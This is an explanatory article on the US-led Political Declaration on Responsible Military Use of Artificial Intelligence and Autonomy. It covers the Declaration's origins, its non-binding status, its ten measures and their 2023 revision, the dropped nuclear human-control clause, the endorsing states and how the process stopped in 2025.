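# The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy

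## What the Declaration is and where it came from

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Declaration) is a voluntary code of conduct for armed forces that use AI. The United States launched it on 16 February 2023 at a summit in The Hague, and reissued a revised version that November with the endorsement of other governments. Endorsing states say publicly that they will follow a short list of good practices, such as testing their military AI systems and training the people who use them. The Declaration does not provide for a court, inspectors or penalties.

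The Declaration covers much more than weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the term "military AI capabilities" includes software that advises commanders, combines intelligence data, runs a payroll or helps to decide whom to promote. Autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, are just one of the many capabilities in scope. Shawn Steene is a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, and Chris Jenks is a legal adviser to the US Army. Only Steene helped to develop the Declaration, but both wrote to promote it, so their commentary is a better guide to what the drafters meant than to how well it works.

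### Political declarations and declaratory regimes

A political declaration is a public statement of what governments intend to do. Unlike a treaty, it creates no obligations under international law. International lawyers generally agree, according to the journal article *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, that a text is legally binding only if the parties intend it to be. Even a solemn text can be non-binding, as the Atlantic Charter of 1941 and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 were.

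Whether a text is legally binding depends on intention, which drafters signal through their choice of words. The State Department's treaty office tells American negotiators, in its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, to keep "treaty", "Parties", "shall" and "agree" out of such texts and to write "should" or "intend to" instead. The Declaration mostly follows this advice. It lists measures that states "should" take, and governments endorse it rather than signing and ratifying it as they would a treaty. The November text does end with a list of things that endorsing states "will" do, a verb the guidance discourages because it can leave the intention unclear. But Steene and Jenks say explicitly that the Declaration neither adds to nor alters a state's legal obligations. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and protects civilians, applies to a state's use of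 AI whether or not that state has endorsed the Declaration.

The non-binding form also meant that the US government did not have to send the Declaration to the Senate, as it would a treaty in the constitutional sense. Since 2022 the State Department has had to report significant non-binding instruments to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) records that the department reported this one under the name "Political Understanding". The department cited only the president's constitutional power to represent the nation in foreign affairs as its legal authority. The United States joined without a vote in Congress, and a later president could withdraw without one.

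A political declaration can matter even though it is not binding. In a submission on a different declaration, about explosive weapons in populated areas, Human Rights Watch (2019) argued that such commitments "carry significant weight" because they set standards and shape what states do. But in The Hague in 2023, the organisation urged the United States not to "tinker with political declarations" and to start negotiating binding law, according to Sterling's (2023) Reuters report, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*. These positions are compatible, since one can welcome a declaration as an addition to the law and still object to it as a substitute for a treaty.

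The phrase "declaratory regime" comes from the study of human rights. *International Human Rights Regimes* (Anaya Muñoz, 2017) uses the political scientist Stephen Krasner's definition of a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures by which states guide their conduct in one area. *International human rights* (Donnelly, 1986) first set out a typology that sorts regimes along two scales. The first runs from purely national standards, through international guidelines, to international norms that allow no exceptions. The second measures how much power states give to common bodies, from none, through promotion, information exchange, policy coordination and monitoring, to enforcement. In a declaratory regime, which sits near the bottom of the second scale, states say what they will do and each decides for itself whether it has done it. The American Declaration of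 the Rights and Duties of Man began this way in 1948, as guidelines with no body to oversee them, whereas the European Convention on Human Rights soon had a court that could bind governments.

The Declaration belongs near the American example, though its promise of continued talks among endorsing states partly fits Donnelly's "information exchange" category. Anaya Muñoz drops that category from his own version of the scale, arguing that human rights bodies do not rest on reciprocity between states. Military restraint often does, so Donnelly's original scale suits this case better. Regimes can also move up the scale. The UN's human rights regime started with a declaration and a commission that could only promote it, and the commission took about two decades to begin monitoring particular countries. The Political Declaration's sponsors also hoped it would lead to something stronger, describing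 it as the "beginning of a process" that would produce strong international norms.

### The American and NATO sources of the text

Very little in the Declaration was new in February 2023. The US Defense Department had published an AI strategy in 2018, and in February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2021 memorandum and a 2022 implementation plan set out how the department should apply them. In October 2021, NATO adopted six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation (NATO, 2022).

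The Declaration borrows individual phrases from the U.S. Department of Defense's 2020 principles and from NATO. The Department's *A Closer Look* gives the 2020 principle on bias as a promise of "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". NATO changed "deliberate" to "proactive", and the November text uses NATO's word, asking states to take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias in military AI capabilities". The demand for data sources, design procedures and documentation that the relevant staff can audit comes from the principle "traceable", and the "explicit, well-defined uses" within which a system has to pass its tests come from "reliable". The ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways comes from "governable", which AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reprints.

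A second source was Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal rule on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and updated it on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the summit. The directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon system before formal development and again before forces field it, with some exceptions. Steene and Jenks cite these reviews as an example of what the Declaration means by senior oversight. The Declaration extends such oversight beyond weapons to any military AI with "high-consequence applications".

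The February text also included a clause that states should keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision about using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows that this wording repeats a working paper that the United States, France and the United Kingdom submitted in August 2022 to a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

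The United States asked other states to endorse the Declaration and adopt practices that it and its allies had already written down for themselves. This gave the promises some credibility, since at least one large military had directives and staff to support them. It also meant that the United States had to change very little, and it gave states outside the alliance a reason to regard the text as American.

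### The dispute in Geneva

When the Declaration was issued, diplomats in Geneva had been debating lethal autonomous weapon systems for nine years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The meetings began in 2014 and were informal until the convention's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. The group drafted guiding principles, which the members endorsed in 2019, but then stalled on what it called the "normative and operational framework" for these weapons.

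The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey in the American Journal of International Law, reports that a clear majority of states wanted a binding instrument. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed a mandate to negotiate one. The United States was among the states opposed. The experts also could not agree on a definition of the weapons under discussion.

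The United States held that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapon systems and that states mainly need guidance on applying it. In 2021 it recommended a non-binding code of conduct. In 2022 it proposed principles and good practices jointly with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and in May 2023 the same six states and Poland proposed draft articles on prohibited weapons, the protection of civilians and accountability. The articles drew on conclusions the group had already accepted, but the group adopted neither the articles nor the rival proposals. The session ended with four sets of non-binding conclusions about compliance with existing law.

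The dispute over whether to adopt a voluntary text or a treaty reflects a disagreement about whether existing law is enough. If it is, armies need good practice rather than new law, and a voluntary text can spread that practice quickly while leaving them free to adapt as the technology changes. American officials added that AI could spare civilians by making the use of force more precise, and that a broad prohibition might prevent this. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, called the American approach "responsible speed". Supporters of a treaty thought existing law was not enough. In their view, guidance on how to apply it would leave the gap open, and the states that most want autonomous weapons would remain free to build them. Many wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for the rest.

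The consensus rule had frustrated both camps, and both looked for a way around it. Some treaty supporters wanted to move the negotiations to the UN General Assembly or to a separate diplomatic conference, the route that produced the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding instrument by 2026. A declaration that governments join one at a time also avoided the consensus rule, because no government can veto it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), published on the day of the launch, traced the motive for the American text to the Geneva talks.

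### Two documents from one summit

The summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised it with South Korea as co-host, and some 2,000 delegates came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). In its invitation for proposals, the Government of the Netherlands (2022) left concerns about autonomous weapons, the subject of the Geneva dispute, to "the appropriate fora" and announced a summit on the broader topic of military AI. The organisers did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier, and Ukraine did not attend.

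Two documents came out on the second day. The first was the summit's own joint statement, the Call to Action. Of the 25 points in the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), the first sixteen mostly set out shared views. Humans should remain responsible and accountable for decisions when they use military AI. An army that adopts AI too late may find itself at a disadvantage, while one that adopts it before enough research and testing may cause inadvertent harm. The requests begin at point 17, and they are mild:

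- States should build up their knowledge through research and training, exchange good practices, and develop national frameworks, strategies and principles.
- Universities and think tanks should study the effects of rapid adoption, above all on how people and machines work together, and propose practical solutions.
- Companies should share their policies on responsible use, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy.

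The remaining points welcome other initiatives, encourage more dialogue and invite everyone to join. The Call affirms the need for safeguards and human oversight, but does not specify how an army should test a system or what should happen when the system behaves in unintended ways.

The text demanded little, so it could attract a wide range of governments. The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, including China, the United States, France and the United Kingdom, all the permanent members of the UN Security Council except Russia. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa are not on it. Israel had taken part in the summit, and Courthouse News counted twenty attending nations that had not signed by the end, for reasons that were unclear at the time. Press reports from the day and the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, speaking from the podium, gave a figure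 of 60 or more supporters, but the official list is more authoritative.

The second document was the Declaration. Jenkins presented it at the end of the conference as a possible "focal point for international cooperation" (Corder, *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative*, Associated Press). It had twelve points, all addressed to states, and gave the detail that the Call left out.

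Accounts differ on how the hosts reacted to the launch. Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, thanked the United States for having "already responded to our call to action" and promised full support. Mahmoud Javadi and Michal Onderco, in a 2024 commentary for the European Leadership Network, write that the launch probably surprised the organisers, and that the Call apparently left out any mention of the Declaration in part to keep China's support. Javadi and Onderco favour REAIM over the American initiative, but a host's thanks at a closing ceremony are also weak evidence that the hosts welcomed the launch. The explanation about China is at least plausible, because its ambassador, Tan Jian, told the summit that countries should oppose the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and should work through the United Nations.

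Some later reports merge the Declaration with the Call to Action and wrongly say that China endorsed the Declaration, when it supported only the Call. Hungary and Ireland are absent from the Call but appear among the endorsing states in the U.S. State Department's November statement, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Iraq, Malaysia and Qatar supported the Call but are not in the November statement. On the day of the Declaration's launch, The Washington Times (2023) mistakenly described it as a "proposed arms control agreement", although the same article quoted the State Department's description of it as "non-legally binding guidelines".

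The United States published the Declaration in February 2023 without a list of endorsing states and sought supporters afterwards. In August a State Department official still described it as a future "launch pad for sustained dialogue among endorsing states". Washington had not announced any endorsing states by 30 October, when *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* appeared. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group on 1 November.

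## What the text asks of states, and what the revision changed

The November text fits on two pages. It opens with a paragraph of general principles, followed by ten measures (A to J) that states "should" carry out, six things that endorsing states "will" do, and loose definitions of AI and autonomy. Most of the measures contain a qualifier such as "appropriate" or "relevant", which makes the Declaration much less strict than it would otherwise be.

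### The ten measures

**Law and senior oversight (A to C).** Under measure A, states should ensure that their military organisations adopt and implement the principles, so a foreign ministry's endorsement is not enough. Under measure B, they should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep the use of military AI consistent with their obligations under international law. Steene and Jenks treat legal reviews as one example of such steps, and would also count training in the law of armed conflict or a system for reporting violations. States should also "consider" how AI could help to protect civilians.

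Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", which the text does not define. The measure does not mention use, which Steene and Jenks say is covered by other measures on legality, care and training. A senior official might therefore have to approve a system before forces field it, but measure C does not call for that official to monitor its use in war.

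**People and bias (D, E and G).** Under Measure D, states should minimise "unintended" bias. Steene and Jenks explain the adjective with the example of a tool that screens personnel for promotion, which an army may want to favour air defence officers or people who speak foreign languages. They also defend "minimize", because no one can eliminate unintended bias. Under Measure E, "relevant personnel" should exercise "appropriate care", which includes obeying the law of armed conflict but has little other fixed meaning.

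Under Measure G, people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand what a system can and cannot do, make "context-informed judgments" about using it, and reduce the risk of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny.

**Design and records (F and H).** Under measure H, every military AI capability should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and a design that suits them. Under measure F, a state's "relevant defense personnel" should be able to understand and audit a capability's development methods, data sources and documentation. Steene and Jenks say the drafters did not intend this access for anyone outside the state's own defence establishment. On that reading, a parliamentary committee or an allied government could not cite measure F to demand the records.

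**Testing and shutdown (I and J).** Under Measure I, testing should be "appropriate and rigorous", cover the system's defined uses and continue throughout its life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, the state should make sure that the system's critical safety features have not degraded. Under Measure J, states should have "appropriate safeguards" against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that shows "unintended behavior". Steene and Jenks say that the precautions under both measures should be stricter when a failure could do more harm.

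That principle is sensible, but it does not specify when a system should stop. *Nova 2, Legion-X, and the AI Political Declaration* (Lieber Institute, 2023), by Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, discusses the problem. A timer may stop a weapon too late or too early. A shutdown whenever the operator loses contact would defeat the purpose of a system built to work without communications. "Unintended behavior" is hard to calibrate as a trigger because many things can degrade a system's performance. Nasu suggests that even a slight fault might justify stopping an armed drone that must distinguish civilians from targets, while poor navigation could be acceptable in a small mapping drone. The Declaration leaves each state to set such thresholds.

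### The six commitments

After the measures, the endorsing states say that they will:

- implement the measures when developing, deploying or using military AI;
- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing it;
- support other appropriate efforts to ensure responsible and lawful use;
- continue discussions among themselves;
- promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add new ones;
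- encourage other governments to adopt the measures, "without prejudice" to discussions in other forums.

Only the first two directly concern what a state does with its own forces. The text sets no deadline or format for the information, and each state decides how much is appropriate. The "without prejudice" wording made it easier for a government to endorse the Declaration while still arguing for a treaty in Geneva.

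### An example: a tool that recommends targets

The Declaration covers any software that advises commanders. This would include software that combines drone video with intercepted signals and gives a commander a ranked list of places to strike, though it is not an autonomous weapon system because the commander makes the decision. The November definition of AI mentions "generating recommendations". The February definition, which DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* quotes, had "taking action" instead.

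During development, the army would have to define the tool's purpose precisely enough to test (H), for example "find rocket launchers in open country and refer them to an analyst" rather than "help with targeting". It would keep records its own auditors can follow (F). It would also look for unintended bias (D), for instance if the training images all came from one region and the tool mistook another region's farm machinery for launchers. A senior official would oversee the project (C), assuming the army accepts that a targeting tool is a high-consequence application.

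The army should also take steps to ensure that its use of the tool will be lawful (B), but a legal review may be difficult. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) points out that few countries have the capacity to review new weapons, and that general-purpose AI is much harder to review than a missile. An army might review a missile but not the software that suggests its targets.

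Before fielding the tool, the army would test it on the kind of terrain and targets it is meant for (I). These tests should be strict, since a wrong recommendation could kill civilians. Commanders and analysts would learn which mistakes the tool tends to make and how easily people come to trust it too much (G). Under measure C, a senior official oversees the decision to deploy the tool, but not the operations that follow.

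Once the tool is in use, staff should take appropriate care (E) and comply with the law (B). They should be able to respond if it behaves in unintended ways, for example by switching it off (J). If the fighting moves from open country into a city, the army's tests no longer cover what the tool is doing. Measures H and I imply that the army should define the new use and test the tool again, though neither expressly forbids the army from continuing to use it.

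An army could do all of this and still use the tool recklessly. No measure sets a maximum error rate or a minimum time for examining each recommendation. If a commander approves a hundred targets in an hour, measure G provides no way to tell whether that reflects good training or automation bias. It covers judgement about using the system, not about each target. No measure requires a person to approve each strike, either. The army could connect the tool directly to a weapon, and the same ten measures would apply to the resulting autonomous weapon system.

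Measure F covers records of how the army developed the tool, but not of which recommendations a commander accepted or why. The document from the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, is more specific, calling for audit trails, incident reporting and clear procedures for investigations. REAIM (2026) also emphasises that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement. These provisions are voluntary too, but they address the part of the example that the Declaration leaves most open.

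### From twelve points to ten

The February text had twelve points, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reprinted in full. Ten of them became measures A to J, in a different order. The revision moved the point on continued discussions to the commitments and dropped the point on nuclear weapons.

| Subject | February text | November text | Effect |
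|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | States "adopt, publish, and implement" principles | Military organisations "adopt and implement these principles" (A) | No duty to publish principles; a separate promise to release "appropriate information" |
| Law | "Effective steps" so that states "only" use AI lawfully | "Appropriate steps"; "only" is gone; states also consider how to protect civilians (B) | Softer wording, with one addition |
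| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence capabilities | "All" is gone; officials oversee "effectively and appropriately" (C) | Mixed |
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" | "Proactive steps" (D) | Little change |
| Care | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No mention of human judgement (E) | Weaker |
| Records | "Auditable" | "Transparent to and auditable by" the state's own defence personnel (F) | Clearer duty within the ministry, but explicitly limited to it |
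| Training | Users understand the system and can make informed judgements | Adds automation bias (G) | Stronger |
| Defined uses | "Explicit, well-defined uses" | Same wording (H) | None |
| Testing | Systems that keep learning need a monitoring process | Monitoring is one possible method (I) | Slightly softer |
| Shutdown | States design systems so that people or software can deactivate them | Deactivation is an example of an "appropriate" safeguard (J) | Weaker on shutdown, but no longer limited to "serious" failures in its other safeguards |
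| Nuclear weapons | Human control of critical actions | No clause | Removed |
| Continued talks | A separate point, including talks on exports | A commitment, with no mention of exports | Moved and narrowed |

According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the State Department already expected endorsing states in February to commit publicly to the principles, apply them and promote them abroad. The November list of commitments added a promise to release information about implementation.

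Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, judged every change except the nuclear one to be either an improvement or very minor. He pointed to the added mention of automation bias and the new demand for transparency. He also thought the revision had dropped the pledge to keep talking, but that pledge is among the commitments. The drafters did drop the plan to discuss how the practices should apply to exports of military AI.

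Depp's verdict is too generous, because he does not discuss the loss of "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, the phrase comes from Pentagon policy, under which autonomous systems should let commanders and operators exercise such judgement over the use of force. The phrase was vague, since "appropriate" could mean very little human involvement, but it was the only wording in the twelve points that tied human judgement to the development, deployment and use of AI in general. The November text mentions judgement only as something that training should make possible. Neither Depp nor Steene and Jenks explain why the phrase was removed.

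The introductory wording changed as well. In February, the U.S. State Department wanted states to implement the practices in the "development, deployment, and use" of military AI and to apply them "across the life cycle". The November version says "development, deployment, or use" and "at relevant stages throughout the life cycle". One innocent explanation is that a country that buys its military AI abroad cannot control how the manufacturer developed it. But the new wording also makes it easier for a government to apply a measure at one stage and say that it has done enough. The legal requirement, however, became broader. The November introduction requires military AI to comply with all applicable international law, while the February sentence mentioned only international humanitarian law.

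### The nuclear clause

The February version called for human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the November version omitted this clause. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called the clause a "cardinal proposal".

The word "informing" made the clause broader than a promise that a person will order any launch. In 1983, as the Washington Examiner recounts, a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly suspected a malfunction and delayed reporting the alarm to his superiors. His job was to inform the people who would decide whether to launch, and the clause would have kept a human in that role too.

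Depp gives the only documented reason for the removal. He writes that many of the states that endorsed the Declaration were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought this would legitimise the weapons. He names no governments and does not say how he learned this. His explanation is credible, though, because later documents that included the same idea also included assurances that human control was no substitute for disarmament.

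The revision did not change American policy. According to Nordot, Paul Dean of the State Department's arms control bureau said in 2024 that the United States would never let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and he invited China and Russia to make a similar statement.

The clause reappeared in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action from the second REAIM summit, in Seoul. The Blueprint, as given in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), repeated the February wording almost exactly but added "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which addressed the objection that Depp describes.

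China did not endorse the Blueprint. The nuclear clause was probably the main reason, but the evidence is indirect. Fortune (2024) reported the refusal without explaining it. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) linked the refusal to an earlier White House statement that China had declined to commit to human control of nuclear decisions, but quoted no Chinese official about it.

Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly declared that humans should stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers less than the Seoul clause because it leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and analysis that reach a leader before the decision. The narrower wording may have made it easier for Xi to agree, though China may also have preferred a bilateral statement to a text that others had drafted.

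On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, its first attempt to address AI in nuclear command systems (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not on their own initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons.

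The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* summarises their reasons:

- Russia thought that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first.
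- France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command systems. China's reasoning was similar.
- Pakistan thought the text too narrow, because AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems.

The Western objection is accurate but limited. The resolution mentions how AI might help disarmament, for example with verification, but not how it might help command and control. Still, the three governments had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of every critical action. The resolution's preamble cites France and the United Kingdom for that policy, but cites the United States only for its narrower statement with China. All three voted against the Assembly's attempt to make their policy a general demand and extend it to whole command systems.

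The A Coruña document of February 2026 has no nuclear clause, although an expert commission set up through the REAIM process had recommended a binding agreement on human control of nuclear use. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) calls the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan had all endorsed the Seoul clause. Even without a nuclear clause, neither the United States nor China endorsed the A Coruña document.

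States still made their own statements on human control. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, both for informing and for executing a president's decision. By July, according to the Arms Control Association, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, had made some statement in favour of human control. They had no common definition of it and were not holding talks on how to implement it.

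At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries in the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

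## Who joined, who stayed out, and how the process stopped

A government joins the Declaration by announcing its endorsement, and no one inspects its armed forces first. One state joined during the first meeting of endorsing states in March 2024, according to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024). A country does not need to have any military AI to join. San Marino, a microstate with a tiny and largely ceremonial military, has endorsed the Declaration.

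### The count

The figures come from American officials, who did not always make clear whether they were counting the United States. Steene and Jenks write that Vice President Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, while Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* gives her figure as 31. On 13 November the State Department named 45 governments, or 46 with the United States.

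Growth then slowed. The Declaration had gained about 14 states in the first two weeks of November 2023, but it took almost another year to gain as many again. In January 2024 Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, counted 51 states, including the United States, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration*. The total reached 54 at the March meeting. In October 2024 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks spoke of "almost 60 nations", according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024).

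The U.S. State Department's list of November 2023 is the best guide to the membership, because officials mostly gave later totals without naming the countries. Of the 45 governments on the list, 36 are in Europe or the Caucasus, counting Türkiye and Cyprus. Four are in the Asia-Pacific region (Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea), four are in Africa (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco), and the last is Canada.

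Most of the endorsing governments were American allies. They included 28 of the 30 other countries then in NATO, all except Norway and Poland. Australia, Japan and South Korea have their own defence treaties with the United States, and Sweden joined NATO four months later. The remaining 13 included Austria, Ireland, Armenia and Singapore. No country in Latin America, South Asia or the Gulf had endorsed the declaration.

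The membership became more varied in 2024. Depp mentions the Dominican Republic, and Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* adds Bahrain, New Zealand and Ukraine. By October, DefenseScoop also named Ethiopia, Israel and Panama. Paul Dean, of the State Department's arms control bureau, told reporters that the endorsing states included members of every UN regional group (U.S. State Department, *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean*, 2024).

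### The missing armies

In March 2024, Breaking Defense listed the notable absentees as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, India and most Arab and Muslim-majority countries. Brazil and Saudi Arabia are also missing from the November 2023 list, and press reports don't name either among the later endorsers. Israel was absent at first but had endorsed the Declaration by October 2024, so accounts that still describe it as a non-endorser are out of date.

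One objection to the Declaration is that it does not cover the armies that matter most. Dean saw a risk of "mistake and misinterpretation" if armed forces buy AI tools and use them for tasks their designers never intended. Such mistakes are most dangerous between rivals, but most endorsing states are allies that do not expect to fight each other. An American promise to test its systems might still reassure China a little, but China made no similar promise in return.

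China's reasons are the best documented, although mostly at second hand. Wang reported in November 2023, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, that analysts thought Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its own military options. This fits with the Chinese ambassador's call in The Hague to work through the United Nations, and with China's support for the Call to Action, which placed much lighter demands on armies. The nuclear clause cannot have been the only obstacle, because China stayed out after the drafters removed it.

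The other absences are harder to explain. Russia, Iran and North Korea were unlikely to join any American initiative. Brazil may have objected mainly to the forum, since it co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI in 2025. Some governments share this concern. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) recounts that a 2025 report by the UN Secretary-General noted the view that initiatives outside the UN risk fragmentation and could undermine more inclusive efforts. But preferring the UN does not necessarily keep a state out. Austria has sponsored UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and once proposed negotiating a treaty on them, yet it endorsed the Declaration and agreed to lead one of its working groups.

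American officials answered the objection by pointing to the range of countries that had joined. Horowitz said the endorsing states were "not just the usual suspects", and Dean said the United States had deliberately sought countries at different stages of adopting military AI. A senior State Department official told Breaking Defense that the Declaration could help less wealthy countries "get ahead of the issue" before they invest. Rules for testing and training are easier to write before an army has bought its systems. The official also denied that the United States was trying to bypass the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and argued that disagreements there should not stop countries from making progress elsewhere.

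Supporters hoped that a widely accepted norm would eventually put pressure on the states outside it. Scholars call the point at which adoption starts to spread by itself a "norm cascade". Israel's endorsement is the best evidence that the Declaration could attract more than allies and small states. Israel has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, and it already had Gospel, a system that helps designate targets for strikes. But nothing suggests that China, Russia or India moved any closer to endorsing.

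The claim of broad support was also somewhat overstated. About two-thirds of the governments on the November 2023 list were formal American allies, and many of the rest have small armed forces. The argument about helping countries prepare early is stronger because it holds even if China never joins. Those countries would still need someone to provide the help, which was the purpose of the follow-up meetings.

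### The Maryland meeting and the working groups

The endorsing states held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland, near Washington. The State Department organised it with the Pentagon, and a research centre at the university co-hosted it. The University of Maryland counted 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of whom attended online. Of those countries, 46 had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*. Eight other endorsing states did not attend.

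The delegates included officers and civilians. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were turning the principles into policy. Unintended bias came up repeatedly. The Pentagon also presented its Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of guides and tools for checking that a project follows the Pentagon's AI principles. It had put the toolkit online a few months earlier so that other governments could use it.

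The Pentagon's approach shaped much of the agenda. Madeline Mortelmans, then the acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, said the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". She said the United States did not want to impose its standards on countries with different institutions, and that it could learn from others, such as Ukraine, which has used AI in war.

The delegates set up three working groups to continue until the next plenary:

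| Working group | Leaders | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses, rigorous testing, and safeguards such as the ability to switch a system off |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Training, appropriate care, and documentation that the relevant staff can understand and audit |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, and unintended bias |

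Together, the groups covered nine of the ten measures, leaving out only measure A, the general instruction to adopt the principles. The United States took the most technical group because, Mortelmans said, it had the most to contribute there.

Endorsing states around the world were to take turns hosting a plenary every year. Between plenaries, smaller groups would hold workshops, exchanges and wargames and report back. Each plenary would record the lessons and set the next year's agenda. The second was due in 2025, but the delegates had not chosen a location.

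Unlike the REAIM summits, these meetings were mainly for governments and took place in private. Mallory Stewart, the State Department's assistant secretary for arms control, told Breaking Defense that this let officials discuss the problems they were having. Officials probably do speak more freely about a failed test or a missing legal review in private, but outsiders could not easily judge whether the working groups were achieving anything.

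### The halt in 2025

The process ended after the change of administration in Washington. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published just before the A Coruña summit of February 2026, says that it "stopped" in 2025, after one plenary and the creation of the working groups. The article describes this as part of a wider American retreat from setting international norms. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, for example, mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle.

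The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn the American endorsement or reaffirmed it. The closest thing to an official position is the United States' *Explanation of vote*, a statement to a UN committee in late 2025. It calls the United States the "gold standard" for military AI and says the US military was the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. The Declaration drew on both the policy and the principles, but the statement does not mention the Declaration. It welcomes "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN", which could describe either the Declaration's meetings or private talks with allies.

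The United States therefore still seems to be an endorsing state. The November text has no procedure for leaving, so a government that loses interest can stop taking part. But the text also says that endorsing states "will" continue their discussions. The United States convened those discussions and then let them lapse, which is hard to reconcile with that commitment.

Other members could have taken over, but the United States had written the text, organised the only plenary and supplied much of the expertise. Rotating hosts might have made the process less dependent on Washington, but the plan ended before another country held a meeting. Just Security suggests that the REAIM summits could take up the practical questions that the Declaration's process left unresolved.

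### Support for other voluntary rules

Many of the same governments have continued to support voluntary rules. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul, according to Just Security. The United States was among them, but China was not.

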